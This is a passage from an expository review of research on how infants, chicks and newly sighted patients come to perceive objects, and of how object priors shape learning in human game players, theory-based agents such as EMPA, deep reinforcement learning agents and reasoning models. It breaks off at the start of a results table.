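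Solidity means that two objects can't occupy the same space. In an experiment that Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe, a ball rolls behind a screen that also hides part of a wall. When the screen lifts, the ball is resting either against the near side of the wall or beyond it. Infants look longer when the ball is beyond the wall, and Margoni and colleagues report that the youngest infants to pass a solidity test of this kind were two and a half months old.

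### The case against early object knowledge

In 1990, Alan Slater and colleagues showed newborns the moving rod and block and got the opposite result to Kellman and Spelke's. The newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had taken the two visible ends for separate things. Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin found in 1995 that two-month-olds could perceive a single rod, but only when a smaller block left more of it in view. Johnson and colleagues later tracked the eye movements of three-month-olds and found that those who perceived one rod had looked longer at its visible parts. These results suggest that infants gradually learn to see a partly hidden object as a whole, partly by learning where to look.

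Defenders of core knowledge reply that newborns may have the principle but not the eyesight to apply it. If they barely register the rod's slow movement, they can't use it to tell that the two ends are connected. In 2006, Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found support for this by making the rod jump between positions instead of sliding. Newborns then looked longer at the broken rod, as older infants do. They therefore seem able to perceive the ends as connected within days of birth, though only under favourable conditions. Stahl and Feigenson (2017), in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, also note that researchers can sometimes observe core knowledge in newborns.

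The rotating screen faces a different objection. Infants who have seen a display only briefly often prefer it to a new one, apparently because they haven't finished taking it in. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, showed how this could produce Baillargeon's result without any knowledge of hidden boxes. In their model, the looking times are

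impossible event (180°) = L − s + b + p

possible event (120°) = L + s + b − p

L is the general level of looking, s is the effect of a change in the screen's movement, b is the effect of the box appearing, and p is the effect of impossibility. The difference between the two is 2p − 2s. If infants still prefer the familiar movement, s is negative, so they will look longer at the impossible event even if p is zero.

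To separate the two effects, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events, including the impossible one, and then tested each infant on four events. The relation between the old event and the new one explained how long the infants looked, whether or not the new event was impossible. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen the screen move on three trials were more likely to prefer the familiar movement than those who had seen it on seven trials.

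Margoni and colleagues reply that a preference for the familiar swing should also have appeared without the box, but Baillargeon's infants then looked equally at both swings. The preference should also have been strongest in infants who habituated slowly, because they had taken in the least, but only those who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event. These are good defences of Baillargeon's data, but they don't explain why Bogartz and colleagues found no effect of impossibility in theirs. The rotating screen is therefore weak evidence on its own. Tests with no habituation phase are more persuasive because they give infants no familiar event to prefer. In one test described by Margoni and colleagues, infants of four and a half months looked longer when a hand let go of a box in mid-air and the box stayed there, but not when the hand kept hold of it.

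Pooled results from many experiments suggest that novelty and expectation both affect how long infants look. How thoroughly infants have habituated predicts only how long they look at displays that look new, while their age predicts only how long they look at unexpected events.

Other measures don't always agree with looking time. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* used pupil widening as a sign of surprise. Infants of 18 months responded when an object that should have been behind a screen turned out to be missing, but those of 10 months did not. Because the test worked with the older infants, the younger ones' failure is some evidence that they lack knowledge of hidden objects. But one failure can't show that the knowledge is absent, because a test can require more attention or memory than an infant has.

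### What infants learn about objects

Researchers agree that infants' knowledge of objects grows. In *Object individuation*, Wilcox (1999) showed infants an object that went behind a screen and a different one that came out on the other side. Infants who understood that there were two objects should look longer when the screen was too narrow to hide both. Infants looked longer at four and a half months when the objects differed in shape or size, at seven and a half months when they differed in pattern, and only at eleven and a half months when they differed in colour.

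Infants also learn about hidden objects one kind of event at a time. Susan Hespos and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2001 that infants of four and a half months are surprised when a tall object disappears completely behind a short screen. When the object disappears inside an equally short container, infants are not surprised until about seven and a half months. An infant could therefore know that objects persist without knowing to compare heights in both cases.

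Seeing an object once can change how an infant later divides a scene into objects. In 1998, Amy Needham and Baillargeon showed infants of four and a half months a cylinder and a box side by side. The infants didn't seem to know whether they were looking at one object or two. After a brief look at the box alone, even on the previous day, they treated the cylinder and box as two objects.

Early expectations may also guide what infants learn next. In an earlier study by Stahl and Feigenson, 11-month-olds who saw a toy apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it afterwards, while those who saw one float tended to drop it. Both groups were testing the property that had surprised them. An expectation that is only roughly right can therefore help a learner, who can investigate where it fails.

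### Perceptual learning

The psychologist Eleanor Gibson described perceptual learning as differentiation, which means starting to use features that were always in the input, rather than collecting facts about objects. In an experiment that she and James Gibson published in 1955, people looked at a scribbled coil and then tried to pick out exact copies of it from a pack of similar scribbles. The others differed in the number of turns, how far the coil was stretched, or the direction it faced. Nobody told the participants whether they were right. Adults needed about three runs through the pack, and children needed more. Participants made fewer mistakes as they began to notice how the scribbles differed.

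Philip Kellman, who had run the rod experiments with Spelke, later turned this idea into a training method. Learners classify hundreds of short, varied examples and find out at once whether they are right. In a study with Mary Kaiser, people with no flying experience practised reading aircraft instruments this way. After about an hour, they were as accurate as experienced pilots who were new to the exercise, and faster. Kellman distinguishes discovery, which is finding the relevant features or relations, from fluency, which is extracting them with less time and effort. In machine learning terms, discovery changes the learner's representation, and any rule it learns afterwards can use the new features.

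Perceptual learning can also create new units that behave like objects. In *Unimodal statistical learning produces multimodal object-like representations*, Lengyel and colleagues (2019) showed adults scenes of tightly packed abstract shapes. Certain pairs of shapes always appeared side by side, but no gap or outline marked them as pairs. The participants then used a robotic device to pull scenes apart with both hands, and they pulled harder when this meant splitting a pair. They had never felt the shapes, so learning from sight must have shaped their expectations about touch.

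Other participants learned the pairs by pulling instead, because breaking a pair took more force than separating two neighbouring pairs. They later recognised the pairs by sight, although the images they had seen gave no clue to the pairings.

This makes it plausible that infants could discover particular objects from statistics alone, by noticing which parts go together. But adults already know that connected things resist being pulled apart and that the same object can be both seen and felt, so the experiment shows how a learner can find new objects, but not how it could acquire the idea of an object.

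### Chicks raised in controlled worlds

Justin Wood's laboratory raises chicks in a world that contains a single object, which no one can do with a child. Chicks can walk on their first day, and *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains that experimenters can control everything they see from hatching. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* describes the method, in which eggs incubate in darkness and each chick then lives alone in a chamber with a screen at either end. The only solid-looking thing it sees is a virtual object on one of the screens. The chicks eat grain because a heap of grain doesn't keep a fixed shape.

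The experiments use imprinting, the tendency of newly hatched birds to stay close to the first conspicuous moving thing they see. After some days with one object, a chick sees two objects on separate screens, and cameras record which one it stays near.

In one of Wood's studies, which *Computational origins of shape perception* later drew on, chicks grew up with an object that had a purple circle on one face and a yellow triangle on the other. They could tell it from an object with a purple triangle and a yellow circle, so they had learned which colour went with which shape from the first object they ever saw.

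Such learning depends on what the animal sees. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes an experiment in which Wood's laboratory raised 11 chicks with an object that had ordinary surfaces and 12 with a line drawing of an object. Each chick saw its object from only a 60-degree range of viewpoints and was tested on 12 such ranges. The chicks raised with ordinary surfaces recognised the object from new angles, but those raised with line drawings performed at chance, even after more than 100 hours of looking. The laboratory had earlier found that the object must also move slowly and smoothly.

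Object permanence, the knowledge that hidden things still exist, seems to depend much less on what chicks see. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised some chicks in a virtual world where nothing hid anything else, and these chicks still passed tests with hidden objects. Others grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind another, as if it had teleported. They saw thousands of these events and no normal disappearances, yet they still searched where the object had disappeared.

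This is the clearest evidence that an animal can have an expectation about objects without learning it from examples. It also shows that such an expectation can be a disadvantage, since in that world the chicks would have done better to learn. According to the review *Thinking chickens*, two-day-old chicks pass some tests with fully hidden objects but have difficulty using an object's direction of movement to predict where it will come to rest.

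Chicks hatch with much more mature senses and movements than human newborns, so the result doesn't transfer directly to humans. But it does undermine the argument that such knowledge must come from visual experience because no brain could contain it beforehand.

### People who gain sight late

Project Prakash, founded by the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha, provides eye surgery for children and young adults in India who have been blind since birth or early infancy, usually because of cataracts. Its patients understand that the world contains objects, because they have handled and talked about them for years, but they lack practice in finding objects by sight.

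In 2009, Ostrovsky, Sinha and colleagues tested three patients, aged 7 to 29, after they gained sight. When shown two overlapping outlines, the patients tended to report every enclosed region as a separate object. In photographs, they divided things wherever the colour or brightness changed, so they saw one animal or ball as several pieces. They did much better as soon as the shapes moved, because the parts of each object moved together. After months of further experience, they also improved on still images.

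The same cues appeared in the same order in Kellman and Spelke's experiments, with motion first and shape and colour later. Ostrovsky and colleagues suggested that learners might use motion to learn the other cues. Once learners have seen from motion that two differently coloured patches belong to one object, they can learn which edges and colours usually go together, and then use those cues when nothing moves.

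Three patients are too few to show that everyone follows this sequence. Their vision was still blurred after treatment, and years without sight may have damaged abilities they once had, so a failure soon after surgery doesn't prove that the ability has to be learned. The improvement on still images is stronger evidence of learning, because it shows that experience can produce at least part of visual grouping, even late in development.

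Connecting sight with touch also takes experience. Richard Held and colleagues reported in 2011 that newly treated patients could match objects by sight alone or by touch alone, but could hardly match an object they saw to one they had just felt. Those who were retested had improved greatly, some within days. The adults in Lengyel and colleagues' study could immediately transfer what they learned about new objects between sight and touch, but they had spent their lives learning how the two senses correspond.

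### What follows for machine learning

An ability that appears at three or four months may be innate or learned quickly. The infant may also have begun with a small bias, such as a tendency to group things that move together, and learned the rest. The evidence fits this last possibility best, at least for vision. Newborns can see the two visible ends of a partly hidden rod as one object if the motion is easy to detect, but infants take most of the first year to start using pattern and colour to tell objects apart.

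Even if the ability were entirely innate, engineers wouldn't have to copy it. A chick has to be able to follow its mother on its first day, but an engineer can train a network on years of video before using it, then copy the trained network as often as necessary. Evolution's solution shows that an object-level prior is useful to an animal in that position, but it doesn't show that the prior would be more efficient or reliable than learning for a network with far more data. The teleporting objects also show how a fixed prior can fail, and a video game can include such objects.

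If infants instead learn the ability quickly, a general network still might not, because infants may have a learning process that networks lack, and they also have different data. A baby who is awake for eight hours a day has had nearly 1,000 hours of visual experience by four months, about as much as DQN's 924 hours of training on *Frostbite*. But the baby continuously sees solid things that move, while many image networks train on unrelated still pictures, which lack motion, the cue that infants and newly sighted patients rely on most. Better data is therefore an alternative to a new architecture, and some researchers have tried this by training networks on a chick's or a child's view of the world.

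Dubey and colleagues compared the order in which infants acquire these abilities with the priors that adults use in games. Core knowledge has also influenced tests for machines. Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, describe how François Chollet based the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) on a short list of such priors, including objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, so that people and machines would depend less on specialised knowledge. For that purpose, it is enough that the people who take the test already have these priors, whether innate or learned.

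## How adults learn unfamiliar games

Infant experiments can show which expectations about objects people acquire early, but not which ones adults rely on when they learn something new. Researchers can test this by redrawing a game so that what adults know about objects such as keys and ladders no longer helps, then measuring how much longer they take to learn it.

### One game, redrawn

Dubey and colleagues made different versions of their key-and-door game. The main versions had the same layout, reward and shortest route, and differed only in how they were drawn. The researchers recruited 120 online players for each version and let nobody play twice. Players knew only that they should use the arrow keys to finish as quickly as possible. They earned a dollar for finishing and had at most 30 minutes.

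In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the objects and ladders, which hid what they meant but not where they were. Another version reversed the meanings by drawing the creature and the spikes as coins and ice cream, the ladders as fire, and the key and door as hazards. To hide which things were objects, Dubey and colleagues returned to the plain blocks and filled all the remaining spaces on the platforms with more blocks, most of which did nothing.

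Other versions hid affordances, the actions a surface or object allows, such as standing or climbing. Textures like those of the platforms and ladders filled the empty space, while the key, the door and the hazards stayed visible. A player could still learn what one platform looked like and recognise the rest. A further version prevented this by giving every platform and ladder its own texture.

| What the drawing hid | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
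|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meanings | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meanings, with misleading ones in their place | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Affordances | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Affordances and visual similarity | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Meanings and objects (decoy blocks) | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these | about 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Recognising the objects helped people work out the goal as well as avoid hazards. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did, and players took longer to try the door once they had the key, even as a share of their total time.

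When everything was hidden, people moved almost at random, and many of those who finished said they had to memorise the route. So many players gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay to $2.25. The 20-minute average therefore probably understates the difficulty. Even so, it exceeds the 13.5 minutes obtained by adding the separate delays to the original time, which suggests that people make up for one missing cue by using the others.

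Changes to the physics and controls slowed people down less. People needed 3.6 minutes when they had to climb ladders by alternately pressing left and right, and about 3 minutes when gravity pulled sideways or the arrow keys worked in reverse.

### What caused the delays

Dubey and colleagues concluded that two general priors matter most. The more important is that visibly distinct things are worth exploring, followed by the prior that things that look alike behave alike. The totals in the table seem to support this, but the versions with the longest times each hide two kinds of knowledge. The decoy version should therefore be compared with the plain-block version, and the varied-texture version with the one that already hides affordances.

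Objects still rank first in added minutes, at 3.4, followed by affordances and similarity at 2.9 each and meanings at 2.5. The order is different in relative terms. Hiding affordances made the game take 2.6 times as long and hiding meanings 2.4 times, while the decoys multiplied an already longer time by 1.8 and the varied textures by 1.6. The experiment is good evidence that all four kinds of knowledge help, but it doesn't establish which helps most.

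Decoys also add places to search for players who believe that distinct things are worth visiting, so some of the delay may come from false leads rather than from losing a useful cue. The two effects can be separated for meanings, because players took 1.8 minutes longer with misleading pictures than with plain blocks, but there was no matching pair of versions for objects.

A busier screen might also slow any player, whatever they know. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven agent on similar versions of a smaller game. The agent earned an extra reward for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict. A standard agent without this reward didn't come close to finishing in 10 million steps. Only removing similarity significantly slowed the curiosity-driven agent. Dubey and colleagues' earlier workshop abstract didn't mention this exception and reported no change in the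 agent's performance.

The exception strengthens the control by showing that the test could detect the loss of a bias the agent did have. But the agent played a simpler game than the people did, and each average covers only five training runs, all successful, so the averages wouldn't show whether decoys made the agent fail more often. An agent that has to search almost everywhere also loses little when there are more places worth searching. Clutter might still impair human vision even though it made little difference to the agent, since people have to pick things out of a crowded scene by looking from one place to another.

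*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) applied the same idea while avoiding some of these problems. A vision-language model, trained on images and text, scores an agent's past experiences so that the agent can learn more from the useful ones. The experimenters redrew the frames that this model saw but left the game and the agent's own view unchanged.

With the normal pictures, the agent succeeded almost every time. It learned more slowly and succeeded less often when keys looked like lava and doors looked like boxes, or when abstract patterns replaced all the objects. The first change is more informative because it made the pictures misleading without adding patterns. Here, knowledge of what keys and doors look like sped up learning, and the vision-language model had acquired that knowledge from data.

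Such knowledge can also make players do worse. Another small game by Dubey and colleagues had a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. The 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. Random play collected almost four times as much reward. The game was designed to penalise this assumption, so the result shows that a prior can lower players' scores, but not how often this happens.

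### Ranking priors by age

Dubey and colleagues noticed that the priors' order of importance matched the order in which infants acquire them. They cited evidence that infants have a basic notion of objects at two months and begin to group things by similarity at three to five months. Infants recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months, and they can't tell a step they can walk down from a cliff until about 18 months. Dubey and colleagues therefore proposed, as a general rule, that the earlier a child acquires a prior, the more it matters when an adult plays a game.

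Data from one game can't support much of this ranking. The effects of hiding meanings and hiding affordances didn't differ significantly, and the times for objects and similarity were almost equal, although players died more often with the decoys. At most, the data support ranking the two early priors above the two late ones, and a random ranking of the four would do the same one time in six. Even that split holds only for total times, since the two late priors had the larger effects in relative terms.

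The ages also depend on the test. The infants Wilcox tested began to use pattern and colour to tell objects apart well after the age that Dubey and colleagues give for similarity. How much each prior matters must vary from game to game, since knowing what a key is for can't help in a game without keys.

A more reliable ranking would need many games, preferably with each person playing both the original and the altered version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) used this design to compare people with agents on 15 Atari games, each with one change to its appearance or meaning. After practising, each person played the original game and then the changed version, for 15 minutes each.

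### Learning curves in Atari

In 2017, a year before Dubey and colleagues published their results, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues found that hiding the meanings of objects made little difference. In *Human Learning in Atari*, they measured how quickly people learned four Atari games they had never played, and compared them with a double DQN (DDQN), an improved version of the deep Q-network. They chose *Frostbite* and *Venture* because people beat the agent at them however long it trained, and *Amidar* and *Stargunner* because the agent eventually beats people.

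People did better than random play within a minute. In all four games, they needed only a few minutes to pass the score the agent reached after 115 hours. In three of the games, they matched a professional tester within 15 minutes.

These curves somewhat overstate how well people played relative to the professional, because each point shows a player's best score so far, whereas the professional's score is an average over 20 games. Tsividis and colleagues also called the comparison with the agent's early scores unfair, since people start with a working visual system and the agent has to learn one.

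The study then varied what new *Frostbite* players knew. One group saw blurred birds, fish, crabs and clams, which were recognisable as objects but not as animals. Another read the game's manual, and a third watched a video of a competent player for a minute and a half. Each group had between 63 and 72 people.

| Condition | Mean score in first game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 356 | 167 to 545 |
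| Blurred | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched a video | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the manual | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Blurring made no significant difference. Tsividis and colleagues argued that people learn fast because they have general priors about objects and build a theory of how the game works, and that specific knowledge of birds or fish hardly helps. The benefit of the manual fits this account, because a reader has no successful player to copy and must turn the description into actions.

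The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Players who see a key in the platform game can guess much of what they must do, but knowing about real birds wouldn't lead them to expect birds to push a person along an ice floe, as they do in *Frostbite*. The blurred version also left the water, ice floes and igloos clearly visible, so players could still use what they knew about those. The confidence intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect. Specific knowledge seems to help when a game follows conventions that players know.

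### How EMPA learns a game

If people learn a game by forming a theory of it, a program that does the same should learn about as fast. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built such a program, EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). Their approach, which they call theory-based reinforcement learning, is a form of model-based learning. Its world model is an explicit set of rules about objects, agents and goals, inspired by the intuitive theories people use from childhood.

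EMPA expresses its rules in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which Tom Schaul designed for simple arcade-style games. A VGDL description has three parts. The first gives each class of objects a type that determines how they move when nothing is in their way. For example, a missile moving right at speed 2 goes from (x, y) to (x + 2, y). Other types move at random, chase something or stay still.

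The second part defines what happens when objects of two classes touch. Objects affect each other only by touching, and one may push, destroy or pick up the other. A rule can also have a condition. For example, the player may pass through a door only when carrying a key. The last part defines when the player wins or loses, which in EMPA's version is always when the number of objects of some class falls to zero.

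With ten classes of objects, this language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. EMPA compares possible descriptions using Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ)

Here θ is a description, s is the sequence of states so far and a is the sequence of actions. All descriptions start out equally probable, so their later probabilities depend on how well each one predicts what has happened. For collisions, a description scores 1 − ε at a given step if it explains every event and everything it predicted did happen. Otherwise it scores ε, a small number.

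If ε is 0.01 and the player's square disappears on touching a yellow one, that single collision makes the rule "yellow destroys the player" 99 times as probable as "yellow blocks the player". EMPA learns this fast because it assumes that collisions always have the same effect and that all objects of a class behave alike. If a rule later fails, EMPA looks for the smallest condition that would explain the failure rather than treating it as chance. For example, if a red square blocks the player until they pick up a green one, the new rule is that red blocks the player unless they are carrying green.

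These assumptions also guide how EMPA explores. One contact reveals most of what there is to know about a pair of classes, so EMPA tries to bring about contact between every pair it hasn't yet seen touch. Ten classes form 45 such pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen contacts can reveal most of the collision rules. When the player picks something up, EMPA sets out to test the player's contact with every class again, so it tries a locked door a second time. It also tries to remove every object of a class, in case that wins the game.

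To plan, EMPA runs its most probable description as a simulator and searches through imagined futures. It scores each imagined state as a sum of three rewards:

V = R_goal + R_subgoal + R_gradient

If the goal is to collect every diamond, the goal reward is for having none left, the subgoal reward is for having fewer left, and the gradient reward is for being closer to the nearest one. The last two guide the search long before the game itself gives any reward. EMPA also discards any imagined state that contains nothing new. An object counts as new if it is on a square where the search hasn't yet placed it.

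A long-term search starts with a limit of 1,000 simulated states, which doubles after repeated failures. While EMPA carries out a plan, it compares each new state with its prediction. It plans again if the player isn't in the predicted position, or if a dangerous object nearby has moved unexpectedly.

### EMPA, people and deep networks

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, which were variations of 27 basic ones. Each person played six games, and 20 people played each game. Every object appeared as a square of a single colour, and the colours changed from one person to the next, so players could not tell what an object was from how it looked. Dubey and colleagues had used plain blocks to hide the same kind of information.

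The measure of learning efficiency was

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the 90 games, and its efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people on 79 of them. DDQN, a deep network, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, a later deep network that combines several improvements to DQN, did no better on average.

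In *Bait*, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA solved all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and couldn't solve the rest within a million. EMPA and people touched deadly objects only a few times, while DDQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

The gap in steps partly reflects how these networks explore. DDQN reduced its share of random actions gradually over 100,000 steps, but people usually finished a game within 1,000. Tsividis and colleagues accepted that the result was unsurprising and said they didn't intend either network as a serious rival account of human learning.

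EMPA also had an advantage over people that isn't reflected in the number of steps. The games kept running while a person was thinking, but they paused for EMPA, which could use up to 24 hours of computing time on each game.

Experiments that removed parts of EMPA are more informative about the object-level prior. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its exploration with random actions, or removed its subgoals, gradients or the rule for discarding states, it failed at many games, about as often as DDQN. These weakened versions still had the objects and the language of rules, so even a very strong object-level prior wasn't enough without exploration and planning that used it. No experiment removed the objects while keeping the exploration and planning, so the results can't show how much of EMPA's advantage came from the prior.

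### What EMPA knew at the start

EMPA's hypotheses were written in a subset of VGDL, the language the designers used to write all 90 games. This subset had 14 possible effects of a collision. EMPA was therefore given the kinds of rules a game could have, though not the rules of any particular game. It also used the VGDL game engine to simulate what would happen next, so once it had the right rules, only the game's randomness limited its predictions.

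EMPA received each state as a list of objects with their classes and positions, along with the events between them, whereas DDQN received an image. EMPA also knew which object the player controlled, what type that object was, what it could shoot, and which objects were walls, though it still had to learn that walls block movement. Tsividis and colleagues said that EMPA could have learned these facts with more computation. Finding the objects in an image would also have been easy, because they were uniform squares on a grid. EMPA's vocabulary for expressing rules is a much bigger advantage, because no amount of extra computation would let it learn a rule it cannot express.

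EMPA can learn these games in about as few steps as people do when it knows in advance what kinds of objects and rules to expect, but this doesn't show that people think in terms of the same kinds of objects and rules. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledged that their approach might not work as well in environments that fit its hypotheses less closely. They also left open whether machines could acquire this knowledge from experience.

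Other experiments give some evidence that people represent games in terms of objects and relations. In *What Is the Model in Model‐Based Planning?*, Pouncy, Tsividis and Gershman (2021) gave the same planner several ways of representing a task and compared its generalisation in new grid games with people's. People's behaviour supported the view that they use rules about objects and relational categories.

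Pouncy and Gershman (2022), in *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning*, found that besides this structure, people bring expectations about what the rules are likely to be. They also found that a theory-based agent learned more like people when it had these expectations. EMPA starts with all descriptions equally probable, so it lacks even the expectation that a game usually has one way to win. It sometimes keeps looking for other ways after people would have settled for the one they had found.

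### From a fixed vocabulary to general models

EMPA also couldn't learn from instructions, although reading the manual had helped people so much in *Frostbite*. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, added this ability to a theory-based agent. Its beliefs about a set of rules T depend on its own experience E and on a piece of advice L:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

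A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed theory T would have written advice L. Someone who believes yellow is deadly, for example, is more likely to write "avoid yellow". In tests with 120 people and ten games, advice helped both people and the agent learn faster, with fewer risky contacts and earlier discoveries. The agent still relied on VGDL, so advice made the theory easier to learn without changing its vocabulary.

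Other successors depend less on a fixed vocabulary because a language model writes their rules as program code. TheoryCoder, the agent in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), reuses abstract concepts it already has and adapts them to each new game. The agent in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) builds its own library of concepts without manual help. It learned faster than existing agents based on language models and processed less text. Both agents' designers still chose to represent the world as an explicit program, but more of the program's content comes from the language model's general training.

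Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, tested models without any such program. On 12 VGDL games, they compared 32 people with EMPA, deep reinforcement learning agents and eight large reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in text before answering. The reasoning models received no training on the games and had no simulator. They read each state as a list of coloured objects with grid positions, and could look back at their earlier observations and reasoning.

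The main measure compared how many steps each system and people took before first winning a level, with 0 meaning a perfect match. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 0.28, EMPA 0.49 and DDQN 3.07, and seven of the eight reasoning models came closer to people than EMPA did. People solved 75% of the levels, the best reasoning model 65%, EMPA 64% and DDQN 28%. These percentages are only roughly comparable, since people had 60 seconds on each level and the models had a limited number of steps.

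General training can therefore replace most of what EMPA's designers built in, at least for games of this kind. But the text gave the models ready-made objects, so the experiment didn't test whether they could find objects in an image. The prompt also explained how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules. Botos and colleagues couldn't control for what the models had learned about games in training.

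The models also used their discoveries less efficiently than people did. After the first win on a level, people needed a median of 32 steps for each further win and EMPA needed 34, while the reasoning models needed 45 to 88. Some repeated their first winning route exactly, including detours that they had identified as unnecessary in their own reasoning. Larger models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it at all.

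Brain scans taken while people played don't yet show whether people and these models learn in the same way. The reasoning models' internal activity predicted brain activity about ten times better than the deep reinforcement learning agents' internal activity or a partial encoding of EMPA's rules did. But Botos and colleagues cleared the models' context at every step, and concluded that the match reflected how the models represented the current state of the game, not how they learned or planned.

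People's comments while they play may be more direct evidence of the theories they form. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they tried to work out the goals of three unfamiliar games from the interactive benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The researchers asked them to put detailed commentary ahead of speed, so the playing times aren't comparable with those Dubey and colleagues collected after asking people to finish as quickly as possible.

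## Agents given perfect object data

An agent may play a video game badly because it fails to find the objects in the image, or because it finds them but doesn't learn what to do about them. Researchers can separate these two problems by giving the agent an error-free list of objects, which in Atari games a tool can extract from the game's memory. If an agent with this list does no better than one that sees only pixels, a better object detector would not have helped the pixel-only agent much. Any improvement is a rough estimate of what a perfect detector could add.

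EMPA also received object data directly, but it had a rule language, an exploration method and a planner as well. Experiments with deep networks isolate the value of object data better, because researchers can change the input and keep the learning method the same.

### Object masks in Frostbite

In *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Lake (2020) took up the challenge that Lake and colleagues had set with the igloo-building game *Frostbite*. They gave object data to Rainbow, the improved deep Q-network that others later compared with EMPA. Rainbow normally sees the last four frames in low-resolution grey. Davidson and Lake added eight masks to each frame. Each mask is an extra image that marks where one kind of object is, such as ice floes, edible fish or the bear.

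They made the masks from the colours on the screen instead of from the game's memory. This works in *Frostbite* because each kind of object has its own colours and appears in a known part of the screen. The network stayed the same apart from the extra inputs to its first layer. The table shows mean scores over ten training runs.

| Input | After 24 hours of play | After 48 hours | After 168 hours |
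|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 2,443 | 4,636 | 9,748 |
| Pixels and eight masks | 2,352 | 6,220 | 14,277 |
| Eight masks, no pixels | 2,428 | 5,366 | 14,698 |
| Pixels and one mask for everything that moves | 4,426 | 7,318 | 13,169 |

After a week of play, the agents with eight masks scored about 50% higher than the agent with only pixels. A pixel network with a similar number of weights did no better than the original, so the gain didn't come from the network's size. But the masks made no difference in the first 24 hours, whereas people learn the game in minutes. Davidson and Lake concluded that object representations alone would not make agents learn as people do.

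The single mask for moving things helped early on. The researchers suggested that it resembles the way young infants pick out objects by their motion. The evidence for this early gain is about as strong as for the later gain from eight masks, since both differences are a little over twice their standard error.

Davidson and Lake also edited the screen to create situations the agents had never encountered, and measured how much reward each network predicted. When fish surrounded the player, the pixel networks predicted less reward than before the edit, although fish are worth points. The networks with eight masks correctly predicted more, and they predicted less when crabs surrounded the player. Their predictions also changed correctly for an alien from another game, whether the experimenters put it in the mask for fish or the mask for dangerous animals. This result is less impressive than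 it sounds, because the mask already labelled the alien as a fish or a dangerous animal.

A harder test put the player on a single ice floe among crabs. In one version, extra floes let the player reach land. In two others, the extra floes led nowhere and the player was certain to die. The networks with masks hardly distinguished the first version from the other two. They could still tell which things were good or dangerous in new scenes, but they couldn't use that knowledge to work out a route.

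### Positions relative to the player

Derstroff and colleagues replaced the image with a list of objects. They trained agents on 13 Atari games, from five random starting points per game, for 40 million frames each, or about 185 hours of play. All the agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free method that improves the policy in small steps.

The list gives each object's type, position and velocity. In the usual version, positions count from a corner of the screen. The alternative, Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor (ORCA), chooses one object as the anchor and describes all the others from its point of view:

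Δp_i = R (p_i − p_a)

Δv_i = R (v_i − v_a)

Here p_i and v_i are the position and velocity of object i, and p_a and v_a are those of the anchor. The matrix R rotates the scene so that the anchor always faces the same way. In the Atari games the anchor is the player's figure, which has no meaningful heading, so R is the identity matrix and the formula only subtracts the anchor's position and velocity.

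In *Freeway*, for example, a chicken crosses a road. Suppose the chicken is at (40, 150) and moves up the screen at 2 pixels per frame, so its velocity is (0, −2). A car at (70, 120) moves left at 3 pixels per frame, so its velocity is (−3, 0). Relative to the chicken, the car's position is (70 − 40, 120 − 150) = (30, −30) and its velocity is (−3 − 0, 0 − (−2)) = (−3, 2).

If both of them move 50 pixels up the screen, the chicken is at (40, 100) and the car at (70, 70), so a network that receives screen coordinates gets new numbers for both. Their relative position is still (70 − 40, 70 − 100) = (30, −30), and their velocities haven't changed. A network that receives relative position and velocities therefore gets the same input as before and doesn't have to learn the right response twice. Translation invariance reduced 10,000 cases to 361 on the grid in the same way.

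Derstroff and colleagues gave both kinds of list to a simple network, which receives the objects in a fixed order, and to a transformer, which treats them as an unordered set. They call the transformer with relative coordinates ORBiT. Each score in the table is a human-normalised interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs to limit the effect of extreme results. The last two columns show how much of their score the agents lost in altered games without retraining.

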